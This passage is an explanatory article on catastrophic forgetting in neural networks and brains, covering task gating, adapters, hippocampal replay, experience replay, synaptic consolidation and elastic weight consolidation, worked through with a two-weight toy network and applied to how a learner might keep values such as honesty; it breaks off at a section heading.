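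In a harder test, the network classified photographs, and its ten outputs stood for different objects in each of 100 tasks. Stabilization alone reached 12.3% accuracy, and the combination reached 50.7%. The network's maximum was 56.5%, measured when it learned each task afresh and did not have to remember the others.

In both tests, the experimenters always told the network which task it was doing, which favored gating. Masse and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot identify the task on its own and probably does not transfer knowledge between tasks. The digit test would reveal little of the second limitation, because shuffled images have little in common at the level of pixels. The idea for gating came from evidence that switching tasks activates different branches of neurons in the brain, but according to *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for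 continual learning* (2024), it isn't clear whether brains use this kind of gating.

### New weights for new tasks

Progressive networks train separate weights for each task. They add a column of units for each new task and freeze the earlier columns. The new column receives connections from the old ones, so it can use what they learned without changing them. The number of links between columns grows faster than the number of tasks. Ten columns have 45 pairs to connect, and 100 columns have 4,950.

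An adapter is a small set of trainable weights added to a large network whose original weights stay frozen. One common kind adds the product of two narrow matrices to each large weight matrix. If the large matrix is 1,000 by 1,000 and the narrow ones have a width of 8, the adapter has 16,000 weights, compared with a million in the large matrix. Removing the adapter restores the original network exactly.

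But freezing the original weights does not preserve the original behavior while the adapter is on. Suppose the two-weight network keeps its weights (0.5, 0.5) and learns the new item with an adapter of (−0.5, 0). The combined weights are (0, 0.5), so the new item correctly gives 0 but the old item gives 0.5. This is the same error as in ordinary forgetting, but removing the adapter undoes it.

A hypernetwork takes a context signal and outputs the weights of a second network, which does the task. Cheng compared eight methods on five tasks, each involving a different pair of digits. The hypernetwork reached 98.8% with no forgetting, while a stabilization method called elastic weight consolidation reached 18.9%. The comparison is uneven because, as Cheng notes, the hypernetwork's own parameters were fixed after joint training, so it did not have to learn the tasks one after another as the stabilization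 method did. A hypernetwork that learned them in sequence could forget how to produce the old weights, so it would also need protection.

Cheng also gave the hypernetwork the wrong context, and its accuracy fell by 97.6 percentage points. The old knowledge was intact, but the network could not use it without the right context. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* describes working out the context as a difficult problem in itself. One approach is to train the gates as well. In *Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units*, networks with fast-changing gating units learned to recover their accuracy soon after each task switch, though they still needed feedback on their answers after a switch to find the right gates.

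### Why separation is a poor fit for values

A skill can be useful even if it works in only one context, but a value has to guide behavior in contexts where the learner never practiced it. Separate weights protect a value from later training by keeping that value out of later tasks. In the gated two-weight network, let the input (1,1) stand for having made a mistake, and the output 1 for admitting it. The network still gives 1 under the old task's gate. Under the new task's gate, which uses only w1, the same input gives 0, so the value survives in w2 but has no effect on the new task.

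The overlap calculation leads to the same problem, because the shared connections that cause interference also carry useful learning from one situation to another. With a = 0.05, only 5% of a lesson in honesty would carry over from one situation to an unrelated one, so the learner would have to learn honesty again in nearly every kind of situation.

Needing to know the context is also a bigger problem for values than for skills. A learner that misjudges the context can fail to apply a value it still has, like the nurse who might not tell a patient about the software's error. Feedback could teach a network to choose the right gate for a skill, but a concealed mistake may never produce feedback.

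It might be better to share the value across contexts and separate only the knowledge of how to apply it. The nurse would then be honest everywhere and learn separately what each hospital requires her to report. Similarly, Rey and colleagues found that the same neurons represented a given person or place in different stories, and they suggest that such codes help people generalize. Their experiment did not test whether the brain represents values this way. But sharing a value would again let training in any context change it. Freezing the value and putting new skills in adapters would protect what is stored, but as the two-weight adapter shows, a new skill can still override it.

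## A fast store, a slow store and replay between them

A learner can keep a value and new skills in the same connections, rather than separating them, by practicing the value while it learns the skills until the connections reach settings that suit both. The right mixture of practice is difficult to get because experiences come in no planned order, and months may pass without an occasion to practice the value.

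In *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) proposed that mammals handle the stability–plasticity dilemma with two memories that learn at different speeds. The fast one stores a new experience at once, then gradually replays it to the slow one, mixed in with other experiences. Psychologists call this complementary learning systems theory. Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland (2016) updated the theory and traced it to ideas of the neuroscientist David Marr.

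### The two memories

The slow memory is the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. It stores knowledge in the same connections it uses for perceiving, speaking and reasoning, and each experience changes those connections only slightly. The fast memory is the hippocampus, which can store a compressed record of an event after one or a few exposures. It represents each event with a small fraction of its neurons, which helps keep memories of similar events distinct.

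When the hippocampus later reactivates the sketch during recall, rest or sleep, its connections back to the cortex restore the original pattern there, and the cortical connections change slightly again. After enough repetitions, the cortex can produce the pattern without the hippocampus. This is the theory's account of consolidation, in which a new memory becomes resistant to change.

The main evidence comes from amnesia. In 1957 Scoville and Milner described a patient, HM, whose surgeons had removed large parts of the hippocampus and nearby tissue on both sides of the brain. He could not remember events after the operation or from the weeks and months before it, but his older memories seemed intact. In some severe cases of amnesia, the loss reaches back 15 years or more. Such patients can still learn skills gradually over several sessions, such as tracing a figure seen in a mirror. This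 fits the idea of a slow learning system that still works without the fast one.

In two experiments that McClelland and colleagues cite, rats performed at chance if their hippocampus was damaged within a day of the experience, and much better if the damage came later. Something about the memory must have changed before the later damage. A simpler explanation, that the brain puts each memory in both stores from the start and the hippocampal copy fades faster, doesn't fit this result, because damage to the hippocampus would then never leave an older memory stronger than a recent one.

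Researchers still dispute how far the transfer goes. According to multiple trace theory, the hippocampus stores a memory again each time the animal retrieves it. *Hebbian plasticity in parallel synaptic pathways* presents a model in which connections outside the hippocampus gradually take over many memories, but a memory can depend on the hippocampus for life if its transfer fails.

### Why the cortex learns slowly

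Memories end up in the cortex, but McClelland and colleagues argue against storing them there straight away. The cortex has to find the structure that many experiences share, and a single experience is a poor sample of that structure.

Suppose a learner keeps a running estimate of the share of birds that can fly, using the rule

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (observation − old estimate)

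The learner's estimate of the chance that a bird can fly is 0.9 when it meets a penguin, which counts as 0. A fast learner with a learning rate of 0.5 gives the penguin as much weight as all the earlier birds combined, so its estimate drops to 0.45. A slow learner with a learning rate of 0.01 treats the penguin as one case among many, so its estimate drops only to 0.891.

Networks with several layers need small steps for another reason. The best change to one weight depends on the values of the others, so large changes made all at once can undo each other's benefit.

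But slow learning is not enough to prevent forgetting. With a learning rate of 0.01, the two-weight network takes longer but still ends at (0, 0.5) if it trains only on the new item. The slow learner also needs interleaved training, in which examples of different things alternate.

### Teaching a network about penguins

McClelland and colleagues showed this with a network that David Rumelhart had designed to learn facts about living things. Given a concept and a relation, such as "robin" and "can", the network had to activate every correct completion, in this case "grow", "move" and "fly". After 500 passes through its facts about trees, flowers, birds and fish, it had developed similar internal patterns for similar things, although nobody had programmed these groupings in. The patterns for robin and canary were close together, and both were closer to salmon than to oak.

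Then they taught it about the penguin, a bird that can swim but cannot fly. In what they called focused learning, the network saw only the penguin facts, over and over. In interleaved learning, it saw those facts mixed in with everything it had learned before. The learning rate was the same in both cases.

The network learned about the penguin much faster with focused learning, but it began to treat all animals, and to a lesser extent plants, as things that swim and don't fly. Its answers about fish improved slightly, because fish do swim, but its answers about birds became much worse. With interleaved learning, it learned the penguin facts slowly but lost little of its other knowledge, because a wrong answer about robins now produced an error that corrected the weights.

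The two-weight network shows the same thing in numbers. Suppose it replays the old item, (1,1) with target 1, after every step on the new item, (1,0) with target 0. The first step on the new item lowers w1 to 0.25, and the old item's output falls to 0.75. Replaying the old item gives an error of 0.25, which adds 0.125 to both weights. The weights after each round of two steps are:

| Rounds | w1 | w2 | Output for new item (target 0) | Output for old item (target 1) |
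|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.281 | 0.719 | 0.281 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.211 | 0.789 | 0.211 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.028 | 0.972 | 0.028 | 1 |
| many | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The network reaches (0, 1), which solves both items, because replay of the old item raises w2. Each replay also restores part of what w1 has just lost, so the new item takes longer to learn. Its error falls below 0.01 after 14 rounds, or 28 steps, with replay, compared with 6 steps without it.

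However, people sometimes learn better when material comes in blocks than when it is interleaved. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports that blocks tend to work better when a short rule governs the task, and interleaving when no such rule exists. It cites the explanation that people can also learn by testing explicit hypotheses. The penguin result applies to learning by gradually changing connections, and a person who can state a new rule may not need interleaving.

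### New material that fits

The original theory suggested that the cortex always learns slowly. Later versions make an exception for new memories that fit a schema, a body of related knowledge the learner already has. *Hebbian plasticity in parallel synaptic pathways* describes the cortex as consolidating such memories rapidly.

Earlier results from Rumelhart's network suggest why. When the researchers added a sparrow and trained the network only on what kind of thing it is, the network developed an internal pattern for it similar to those for robin and canary. The network then answered the other questions about sparrows correctly whenever the answer was the same for robins and canaries.

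Interference depends on the size of the error, so material that fits existing knowledge can also do little damage. If the new item (1,0) had a target of 0.45 instead of 0, the two-weight network's existing answer of 0.5 would be nearly right. Training fully on it would lower the old item's output only from 1 to 0.95. Similarly, a new employer's rules should be quick and safe to learn if they agree with what a person already values, while a rule that conflicts with those values, like the penguin, should be harder to learn without interference.

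Fast learning of this kind may still need the hippocampus. *Offline generative network reconfiguration guides insight-like accelerated learning by assimilation into schema* describes rats that first learned six paired associations and could then rapidly learn new ones. The researchers disrupted hippocampal activity in four rats during the sleep or rest that followed, which interfered with the rapid learning. Four animals is a small sample, but the result suggests that a schema shortens the transfer rather than replacing it.

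### Replay during sleep

The theory requires the hippocampus to reactivate recent experience without an external prompt. In 1994 Wilson and McNaughton reported such activity after recording 50 to 100 hippocampal neurons at once in rats. Cells that had fired together while a rat explored a place fired together again when it later slept in a different apparatus. The pattern was absent from sleep before the exploration, so the cells did not always fire this way. According to *Sleep smart*, later recordings showed that the cells also repeat the order in which they fired while the rat was awake, and that replay in the cortex is coordinated with replay in the hippocampus.

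Most of this happens in non-REM sleep, the part of sleep without rapid eye movements. Three rhythms take part, and *Acoustic stimulation and other emerging approaches to enhance sleep* describes them as nested, with the faster ones inside the slower. *Sleep EEG oscillations and synaptic plasticity in memory consolidation* adds the steps within the hippocampus. Together they give this sequence:

1. Neurons in CA3, a part of the hippocampus, fire in a joint burst. The burst excites the next stage, CA1, and appears in recordings as a sharp wave.
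2. Inhibitory cells in CA1 break the excitation up into a fast rhythm of roughly 80 to 200 cycles per second, called a ripple.
3. During some of these sharp-wave ripples, cells that took part in an earlier experience fire again, in compressed time.
4. Meanwhile the cortex alternates between silence and activity in slow waves, at 0.5 to 4 cycles per second. The active phases bring spindles, bursts of 13 to 16 cycles per second that arise between the cortex and the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain.
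5. A ripple that coincides with a spindle delivers its pattern while the cortex is active, and the cortical connections can then change.

Ripples differ in how much they contribute. *Large sharp wave ripples promote hippocampo-cortical memory reactivation and consolidation* reports that only a minority of ripples in sleeping mice accompany memory reactivation, and that these are unusually large. *Deltas' and spindles' cross-area synchronization and ripple subtypes* classified the ripples of sleeping rats as about 60% medium, 20% small and 20% large. The large ones were closely tied to spindles, with influence running from hippocampus to cortex, and they dominated after tasks in which object locations kept changing. After tasks with fixed locations, the rats had more small ripples, and the influence ran from cortex to hippocampus. This suggests that the hippocampus and cortex influence each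 other during sleep, although the evidence for the direction of influence is statistical.

The human evidence is more limited because few people have electrodes implanted in their brains. *Learned Motor Patterns Are Replayed in Human Motor Cortex during Sleep* followed one paralyzed man who used implanted electrodes to play a sequence memory game. That night, his motor cortex repeated the sequence more often than expected by chance, at one to four times the original speed. In *Sleep spindles mediate hippocampal-neocortical coupling during long-duration ripples*, recordings from surgical patients showed coupling between the hippocampus and cortex mainly during ripples longer than about 59 milliseconds. The study had no learning task, so it did not test whether this coupling helped memory.

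Human concept cells also fire more during ripples in deep sleep. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* reports an effect size of 0.37, but the effect size was 0.36 for neurons that had not responded to the material, so firing during a ripple is weak evidence that a neuron is replaying something. The paper also concludes that reactivation in people reflects what happened in an event but not the order, unlike the ordered replay in rats.

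### Interrupting and prolonging ripples

To test whether replay matters for memory, researchers detect ripples as they begin and interrupt them with a brief electrical pulse or, in animals whose neurons respond to light, a flash. Control animals receive the same stimulation at other times. Several groups have found that suppressing ripples during sleep after training makes rats and mice worse at remembering places.

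Disrupting ripples might harm memory for some unrelated reason, so experiments that enhance them are more persuasive. *Differential ripple propagation along the hippocampal longitudinal axis* cites work in which shortening ripples worsened performance and lengthening them improved it. That work tested working memory, which holds information during a task, so it is not direct evidence about overnight storage. In the study of large ripples, boosting ripples in sleeping mice strengthened reactivation in both the hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain.

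Ripples also occur while animals are awake, and the results of disrupting them conflict. The paper on ripple propagation cites a lasting drop in performance after disruption during learning. But *Disruption of awake sharp-wave ripples does not affect memorization of locations* found no effect in five rats that had to learn which four of eight maze arms held food. It compared 31 sessions with disruption, 31 with control stimulation and 17 with no stimulation. The rats had to learn the locations within a session, so the result is only weak evidence against a role for sleep.

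These experiments also rely on a closer link between ripples and replay than the evidence supports. Widloski and Foster (2025), in *Replay without sharp wave ripples in a spatial memory task*, found that replay can occur in rats without ripples, and suggest that ripples mark a subset of replays linked to learning or novelty. If so, suppressing ripples leaves some replay intact, and finding that memory is unimpaired would not prove that replay is useless.

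### Old and new memories take turns

If the hippocampus replayed only the latest experience, the cortex would undergo the same focused learning that damaged the penguin network. In the 1995 theory, continued exposure to the world supplies much of the older material. Hongyu Chang, Wenbo Tang and colleagues at Cornell University have since found signs that sleep also supplies some of it, in phases separate from the replay of recent experience.

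Mice sleep with their eyes open, according to the US National Institute of Mental Health's *How the Brain Creates New Memories While Maintaining Old Ones*, so the researchers could watch their pupils during sleep while recording from the hippocampus. In Chang and Tang's summary, *Window to the soul* (2025), the pupils shrank and widened in cycles of about a minute during non-REM sleep. Groups of cells tied to new memories were more active when the pupils were small, and groups tied to older memories were more active when the pupils were large.

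The team then trained mice to find sugar hidden in one of several holes on a board, and let them sleep for two hours. When the researchers disrupted ripples only during small-pupil phases, the mice could not find the place afterwards. Disrupting ripples during large-pupil phases did not impair the memory. In another test, mice learned one location over several days and then a new one. Disrupting ripples in small-pupil phases impaired their memory of the new location but not the old one.

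The causal evidence in these tests concerns only the new memory. The pattern of reactivation links large-pupil phases to old memories, but the disruption results that Chang and Tang describe do not include the loss of an old memory. Those results also do not establish whether the separation prevents interference. To test that, researchers would need to block the replay of an old memory while the animal learns something that competes with it, then check whether the old memory fades.

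Separate phases of learning and replay could have the same effect as interleaving. The two-weight network can learn the new item completely, replay the old item until its output is correct, and then repeat the cycle. The output for the old item is 0.5 after the first pass through the new item, 0.75 after the second and 0.875 after the third. The weights still approach (0, 1), but with larger swings than under interleaving.

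Something similar may happen in people at rest. Dash, Claudino and colleagues (2026), in *Constricted pupil states index neural replay during wakeful rest in humans*, measured magnetic signals from the brains of 25 people who practiced a sequence of movements with pauses. Replay occurred mostly when their pupils were small, and more frequent replay was associated with larger improvements over the pauses. This fits the link between small pupils and new learning, but the participants were awake and the study did not cover old memories.

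### Experience replay in machines

The usual machine version reverses the roles. In the theory of the brain, the fast store holds new experiences and feeds them slowly to the cortex. In experience replay, the network trains on new examples directly, and the store, called a buffer, supplies old ones. Each training step goes like this:

1. Take a batch of new examples.
2. Draw a random batch of old examples from the buffer.
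3. Adjust the weights to reduce the error on both batches together.
4. Decide whether to put the new examples in the buffer.

Mixing experiences during training prevents any one stretch from dominating. Dharshan Kumaran told R&D World that mixing served this purpose in the DeepMind networks that learned to play *Space Invaders* and *Breakout*. He compared the networks' buffer of recent play to the hippocampus. Developers can likewise mix safety examples into a language model's further training.

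A small buffer needs a rule for which examples to keep. In reservoir sampling, the first examples fill the buffer. After that, the nth example enters with probability equal to the buffer size divided by n, and replaces a randomly chosen stored example. Every example seen so far then has the same chance of being in the buffer, and the learner doesn't need to know how long the stream will be or where one task ends and the next begins.

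Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, added a change to what the buffer holds. Ordinary replay stores an example with its correct label. Their method, dark experience replay, stores the example with the scores that the network gave to every possible answer at the time. Training then minimizes

error on new examples + α × (stored scores − current scores)²

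where α sets how strongly the network holds to its earlier responses. For a handwritten 2 that looks rather like a 3, the label says only that it is a 2, while the stored scores also record the resemblance.

The stored scores can be wrong, because the network may have been partway through learning when it recorded them. If the two-weight network had stored the old item when its output was only 0.8, replay would pull the output toward 0.8. A variant called DER++ also stores the correct label. If the score and the label had equal weight and nothing else interfered, the output would settle at 0.9.

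The researchers tested these methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The network learned two classes at a time and then had to choose among all ten. With no protection it got 19.6% right, about what it would get by knowing only the last two classes. Training on everything at once gave 92.2%. The accuracies with replay depended on the number of stored images:

| Method | 200 images | 500 images | 5,120 images |
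|---|---|---|---|
| Experience replay | 44.8% | 57.7% | 82.5% |
| Dark experience replay | 61.9% | 70.5% | 83.8% |
| DER++ | 64.9% | 72.7% | 85.2% |

Replaying 200 images, 0.4% of the 50,000 in the full training set, more than tripled the score achieved without protection. Stored scores helped most when the buffer was small. Two methods that only slow down changes to important weights stayed at 19.5%, no better than using no protection.

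A learner needs a larger buffer when it has more classes to tell apart. When Buzzega and colleagues told the network which pair of classes each test image came from, ordinary replay with a buffer of 200 images reached 91.2% accuracy. On a harder set with 200 classes, a buffer of that size holds about one image per class, and ordinary replay reached only 8.5%, against 7.9% without any protection. DER++ with 5,120 images reached 39% on this set, compared with 60% for training on all the data at once. The researchers trained their networks from scratch on photographs, so their figures are a poor guide to the buffer size a large pretrained model would need.

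### Replay with no stored examples

A brain has to regenerate old patterns from its connections because it keeps no exact recordings. A network might do the same instead of keeping a buffer. McClelland and colleagues cite simulations in which random activity sometimes settled into patterns that a hippocampus-like network had stored earlier.

Made-up examples have to resemble the real ones to prevent forgetting. Suppose we copy the two-weight network before the new training and use the copy to label random inputs. If the input is (1,1), the copy outputs 1, and replaying that pair alongside the new item leads to (0, 1) as before. If the input is (0,1), the copy outputs 0.5. Replaying that pair keeps w2 at 0.5, so the network ends at (0, 0.5) and forgets the old item, just as it would without replay.

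The copy has to be made before training on the new item. Once that training is complete, the network's own answer to (1,1) is 0.5, and replaying that answer would only rehearse the mistake.

Learning without Forgetting, an existing method, uses no old inputs. It records how the network responds to the new examples before training on them, then tries to limit how far those responses shift. In the CIFAR-10 test it scored 19.6%, the same as no protection. The two-weight network shows why this can fail. It originally responded to the new item with 0.5, which it has to unlearn, and preserving that response doesn't help with (1,1). Some record of the past seems hard to avoid, and theorists have proved that perfect retention requires memory.

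### What replay leaves unprotected

Unlike separate weights, replay doesn't require a signal identifying the task. At (0, 1), the two-weight network gives both correct answers without one. A value rehearsed alongside new skills can therefore stay active while the learner uses those skills, rather than only when the right gate is open.

But replay protects only the examples the learner replays and whatever happens to share their solution. The network's response to the input (0,1) still doubles with replay, because no stored example covers it. For values, the missing examples are likely to be the important ones. Suppose a learner has had a million experiences, of which 100 were chances to cheat unobserved. A reservoir of 200 examples would hold 0.02 of them on average, and about 98% of the time it would hold none. A designer can reserve space for rare cases, but only for those they anticipate.

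Replay also doesn't distinguish values worth keeping from those the learner has good reason to give up. If new experience teaches that the answer to (1,1) is now 0, but the buffer supplies the old answer of 1 equally often, the network settles near 0.5. Dark experience replay is more conservative because it preserves the learner's past responses whether or not they were right, much as a person who rehearsed their childhood reactions would keep their prejudices along with their kindness.

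In brains, replay can change the memory it preserves. McClelland and colleagues give the example of someone who watched Neil Armstrong step onto the moon during a party for their grandfather's 70th birthday. If the person later recalls Armstrong's words in many settings, without the party, the cortex gradually learns the words but not where the person first heard them. The hippocampal memory fades while the cortex is slowly learning, so details that belong to only one occasion tend to disappear before the cortex has learned them.

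That bias may suit values, because they apply across many situations. A nurse who has been honest with hundreds of patients could forget nearly all of those conversations and still be honest. The bias suits her less if her commitment to honesty rests on one event, such as a concealed mistake that hurt someone early in her career. She may need to keep recalling that event, and her memory of it will retain less and less of what happened.

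## Slowing change in the connections that matter

Replay preserves a memory by practicing it again. A learner can also make the connections that store the memory harder to change, so that new learning mostly changes other connections. This method doesn't require old examples, but the learner has to know which connections matter. Brains seem to mark them physically, at the junctions between neurons. Engineers calculate an importance weight for each connection, a number that measures how strongly earlier learning depends on that connection.

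### Synapses that keep their changes

Neurons pass signals to each other at synapses, and activity can strengthen or weaken these connections. To store a long-term memory, a synapse must keep its new strength even though the cell continually replaces the synapse's proteins. *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* describes a hypothesis for how this happens, called synaptic tagging and capture. A learning event changes the synapse and leaves a temporary tag on it. If a trigger event makes certain proteins available, the tagged synapse captures them and the change lasts; otherwise, it fades.

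The same review describes a simulated network that learned to recognize three stimuli. Without consolidation, activity kept circulating in the groups of neurons that represented the stimuli, even when no stimulus was present. This gradually weakened the connections from the input to those groups. A network can therefore retain a memory that no outside stimulus will activate.

The physical evidence comes from dendritic spines, small bumps on a neuron's branches that carry many of its synapses and swell when those synapses strengthen. Yang, Pan and Gan followed spines in mice in 2009. According to *The Role of Actin Cytoskeleton in Dendritic Spines*, a fraction of the spines that formed during learning lasted for weeks, and animals with more stable spines performed better. This is a correlation, so good learners might have stable spines for some other reason.

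In 2015, Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues went further and removed the changes, using an engineered protein that collects in recently strengthened spines and shrinks them under blue light. *Neuronal Activity at Synapse Resolution* reports that animals trained to balance on a rotating rod lost that skill when the researchers shone the light, but could still do a different task they had learned earlier. *Synaptic Ensemble Underlying the Selection and Consolidation of Neuronal Circuits during Learning* reports that more than half of the spines that strengthened when animals learned to cross a beam had not strengthened during training on the rod. Repeating the same task strengthened the same spines again.

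These results show that a skill depends on particular spines and that two skills can use partly different ones, but not that the brain protects those spines from later learning. To test that, researchers would have to make the spines easier to change, teach the animal something new, and see whether the old skill disappears.

### How long a synapse can hold a memory

Theorists have calculated how much protection a synapse could provide. Suppose a brain area has N synapses, each either strong or weak, and storing a memory changes each one with probability q. An ideal observer who can see every synapse looks for the trace of one memory among the random changes that other memories cause. The trace starts at about q√N times the noise, and each later memory overwrites a fraction q of what remains. After t more memories,

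strength of the trace = q√N × e^(−qt)

The observer loses the memory when the strength falls to 1, at t = ln(q√N)/q. With a million synapses and q = 0.1, that is after about 46 memories. Adding synapses barely helps, since a hundred million would extend the lifetime to only 69 memories. Lowering q to 0.01 shows the stability–plasticity dilemma, because it would extend the lifetime with a million synapses to 230 memories, but each trace would start out a tenth as strong.

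Fusi, Drew and Abbott proposed the cascade model in 2005 to address the stability–plasticity dilemma. In the model, a synapse is either strong or weak, but each strength has a series of hidden levels. When an event would strengthen a synapse that is already strong, the synapse drops one level instead. The deeper it is, the less likely a later event is to weaken it. Synapses near the top can record new memories while those further down keep old ones.

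In *Computational principles of biological memory*, Benna and Fusi (2015) improved on this with a model they compare to a row of beakers joined by tubes. The level of liquid in the first beaker represents the strength of the synapse. Strengthening adds liquid and weakening removes it. Each beaker is twice as large as the one before, and the tubes get narrower along the row, so a change spreads quickly at first and then ever more slowly. Liquid also flows back, so if a long series of strengthening events has filled the large beakers, they refill the first one after a brief weakening. In the model, weakening lasted if it followed 5 strengthening events but soon faded if it followed 50.

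In both models, the trace can start at about √N times the noise. How long it lasts then depends on how it decays:

| Synapse | Decay of the trace | Growth of lifetime with N | Rough lifetime for a million synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two states, no hidden levels | exponential | ln N | 46 memories (at q = 0.1) |
| Cascade model | 1/t | √N | 1,000 memories |
| Beaker model | 1/√t | almost N | up to 1,000,000 memories |

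The last two lifetimes leave out constants, so only their scale is meaningful. The extra machinery is modest, since ten beakers can span about two million time steps. Changes can't decay much more slowly than 1/√t in this setting, because the remains of old changes would accumulate and the synapse's strength would grow without limit.

Benna and Fusi assume that memories are random and unrelated, and that strengthening and weakening balance out. Memory in the model gets drastically worse without that balance. Real learning breaks these assumptions, which may be why the cascade model has had limited success in deep networks. Researchers could test the theory in a laboratory by strengthening and weakening a synapse at random about a thousand times. If the theory is right, the synapse's resemblance to its earlier state should decline in a straight line against the logarithm of time.

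A synapse of this kind protects frequently repeated changes, whether or not they were important. It also responds to timing. In one simulation, three strengthening events left the largest lasting change when they came about 40 seconds apart, and a smaller one when closer together or further apart. If values depend on such synapses, regular practice should protect them better than one intense period of training.

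### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced a method that protects connections according to their importance. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) starts from Bayes' rule, which says how to update a probability when new evidence arrives. Training a network amounts to looking for its most probable weights, given the data. If the data come from an old task A and a new task B, then

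log p(weights | A and B) = log p(B | weights) + log p(weights | A) + constant

The first term on the right is the ordinary error on the new task with its sign reversed. The second is the old posterior, which gives the probability of every setting of the weights given task A. It contains all the information about A that the learner needs, so a learner that had it could discard the old examples.

The exact posterior is too complicated to calculate for a large network. EWC replaces it with a bell curve centered on the weights at which the old training ended. The logarithm of a bell curve is a parabola, so the old task turns into a quadratic penalty. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (2025) writes the result in this form:

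total error = error on new task + (λ/2) × Σ F_i × (w_i − old w_i)²

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty, and F_i is the Fisher information of weight i, which measures the weight's importance. It is the squared slope of the log probability of the network's answers with respect to that weight, averaged over the old data. A weight is important if a small change in it would make the old answers much less probable. The penalty acts like a spring that pulls each weight back toward its old value, and the spring is stiffer for more important weights.

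In the two-weight network, the old item is (1,1) with target 1, the new item is (1,0) with target 0, and the weights start at (0.5, 0.5). If we treat the output as the center of a bell curve with variance 1, the importance of each weight is the square of its input on the old item, so both are 1. With λ = 1, training minimizes

½·w1² + ½·(w1 − 0.5)² + ½·(w2 − 0.5)²

The first term pulls w1 toward 0, and the second pulls it back toward 0.5 equally hard. It settles at 0.25, while w2 stays at 0.5. Other penalty strengths give other compromises:

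| Penalty strength λ | w1 | w2 | Output for new item (target 0) | Output for old item (target 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| 99 | 0.495 | 0.5 | 0.495 | 0.995 |

The two errors always add up to 0.5, so a stronger penalty only moves the error from the old item to the new one. Yet the weights (0, 1) would eliminate both errors. EWC doesn't find them because it penalizes changes to each weight separately and doesn't account for how a rise in w2 could make up for a fall in w1.

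That information is in the full Fisher matrix, which has an entry for every pair of weights. EWC normally keeps only the entries on the diagonal, where each weight pairs with itself. For the old item all four entries are 1, and the penalty becomes

½·(w1 + w2 − 1)²

The penalty exactly equals the squared error on the old item, so training with it is the same as training on both items, and it ends at (0, 1) with no loss on either. In a larger network, the penalty would only approximate this error, and the approximation would get worse as the weights moved away from their old values.

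The full matrix takes a lot of storage, because a network with a million weights has a matrix with a trillion entries. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) argues that in diffusion models, a common type of image generator, a rank-1 matrix approximates the full one. A rank-1 matrix of this kind is the product of a list of numbers with itself, so a network with a million weights needs to store only a million numbers. The approximation is exact for the two-weight network, because that network has only one old item to retain.

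A penalty changes the values the weights settle at. A lower learning rate can't replace it, because the weights still move toward the same values, just more slowly, so it only delays forgetting.

### What EWC achieved on digits and games

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on the kind of shuffled-digit tasks that Masse and colleagues later used. Plain training forgot the first task as it learned the second. A penalty with the same strength on every weight preserved much of the first task but left too little freedom to learn the second properly. EWC did well on both. (In the two-weight network EWC has no such advantage over a uniform penalty, because both weights matter equally.)

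The researchers also checked whether the network was giving each task its own weights. When the shufflings were very different, the tasks relied on different weights near the input but shared weights near the output, where the digit labels were the same. So EWC, unlike strict separation, lets tasks share weights for what they have in common. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the digit test in a paper also called *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, and added a version with rotated digits. They too found much less forgetting, but slightly slower learning on new tasks.

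In a harder test, an agent switched between ten Atari games. Its score on each game was capped at 1, which meant human-level play, so the maximum total was 10. Without EWC, the total stayed below 1. With EWC, the agent learned to play several games, though it scored less than ten separate networks would have. Besides EWC, the agent relied on replaying recent experience from each game, a few weights reserved for each game, and a module that worked out which game it was playing.

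To find out why EWC fell short, the team added random noise to the weights of an agent trained on one game. Noise that mostly spared the important weights did less damage than noise spread evenly, so the importance values were informative. But the team also tried noise restricted to directions that should not have affected the game at all. It did just as much damage as the noise that mostly spared the important weights, which showed that EWC had underestimated how much some weights mattered.

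### When confident answers look unimportant

The importance values can also be wrong in a more systematic way. *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (2026) points out that in a network that sorts things into classes, the slope shrinks as the network grows more certain of the right answer. If the network gives the right answer a probability p, the importance of the weights leading to that answer is proportional to (1 − p)², so raising p from 0.9 to 0.999 divides their importance by 10,000.

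The low number is correct for small changes in the weights, which would hardly affect so confident an answer. But new training can move the weights a long way, and Fisher information measures only the effect of small changes, so EWC may give less protection to the things the network has learned best.

*World Model for Battery Degradation Prediction Under Non-Stationary Aging* (2026) reports a case in which the penalty had no effect. The researchers calculated importance after training had converged, using the slope of the actual error, which is close to zero once the network fits its data. The resulting penalty was about one ten-thousandth of the ordinary error, so they had to calculate importance partway through training instead. Using the slope of the actual error would also fail in the two-weight example. The old item's error is exactly zero at (0.5, 0.5), so both importances would be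 zero and the network would forget as if it had no penalty. The importance values (1, 1) come from considering the whole range of answers to which the network assigns some probability.

Synaptic intelligence, which Zenke, Poole and Ganguli published in 2017, avoids this problem by tracking importance throughout training. At each step, it multiplies the change in a weight by the slope of the error to estimate how much that change reduced the error. It adds up these estimates over the whole task, then divides the total by the square of the distance the weight has moved. The result replaces F_i in a quadratic penalty.

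Suppose the two-weight network learned the old item in small steps from (0, 0). Its error, ½ × (target − output)², fell from 0.5 to 0, and each weight is credited with half of that drop, 0.25. Each weight moved by 0.5, so its importance is 0.25/0.5² = 1. These are the same values as before, but they were accumulated while the network was still getting the item wrong, so they don't vanish once it gets the item right. However, synaptic intelligence also gives each weight a separate spring, so it too would miss (0, 1).

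### From forgetting to rigidity

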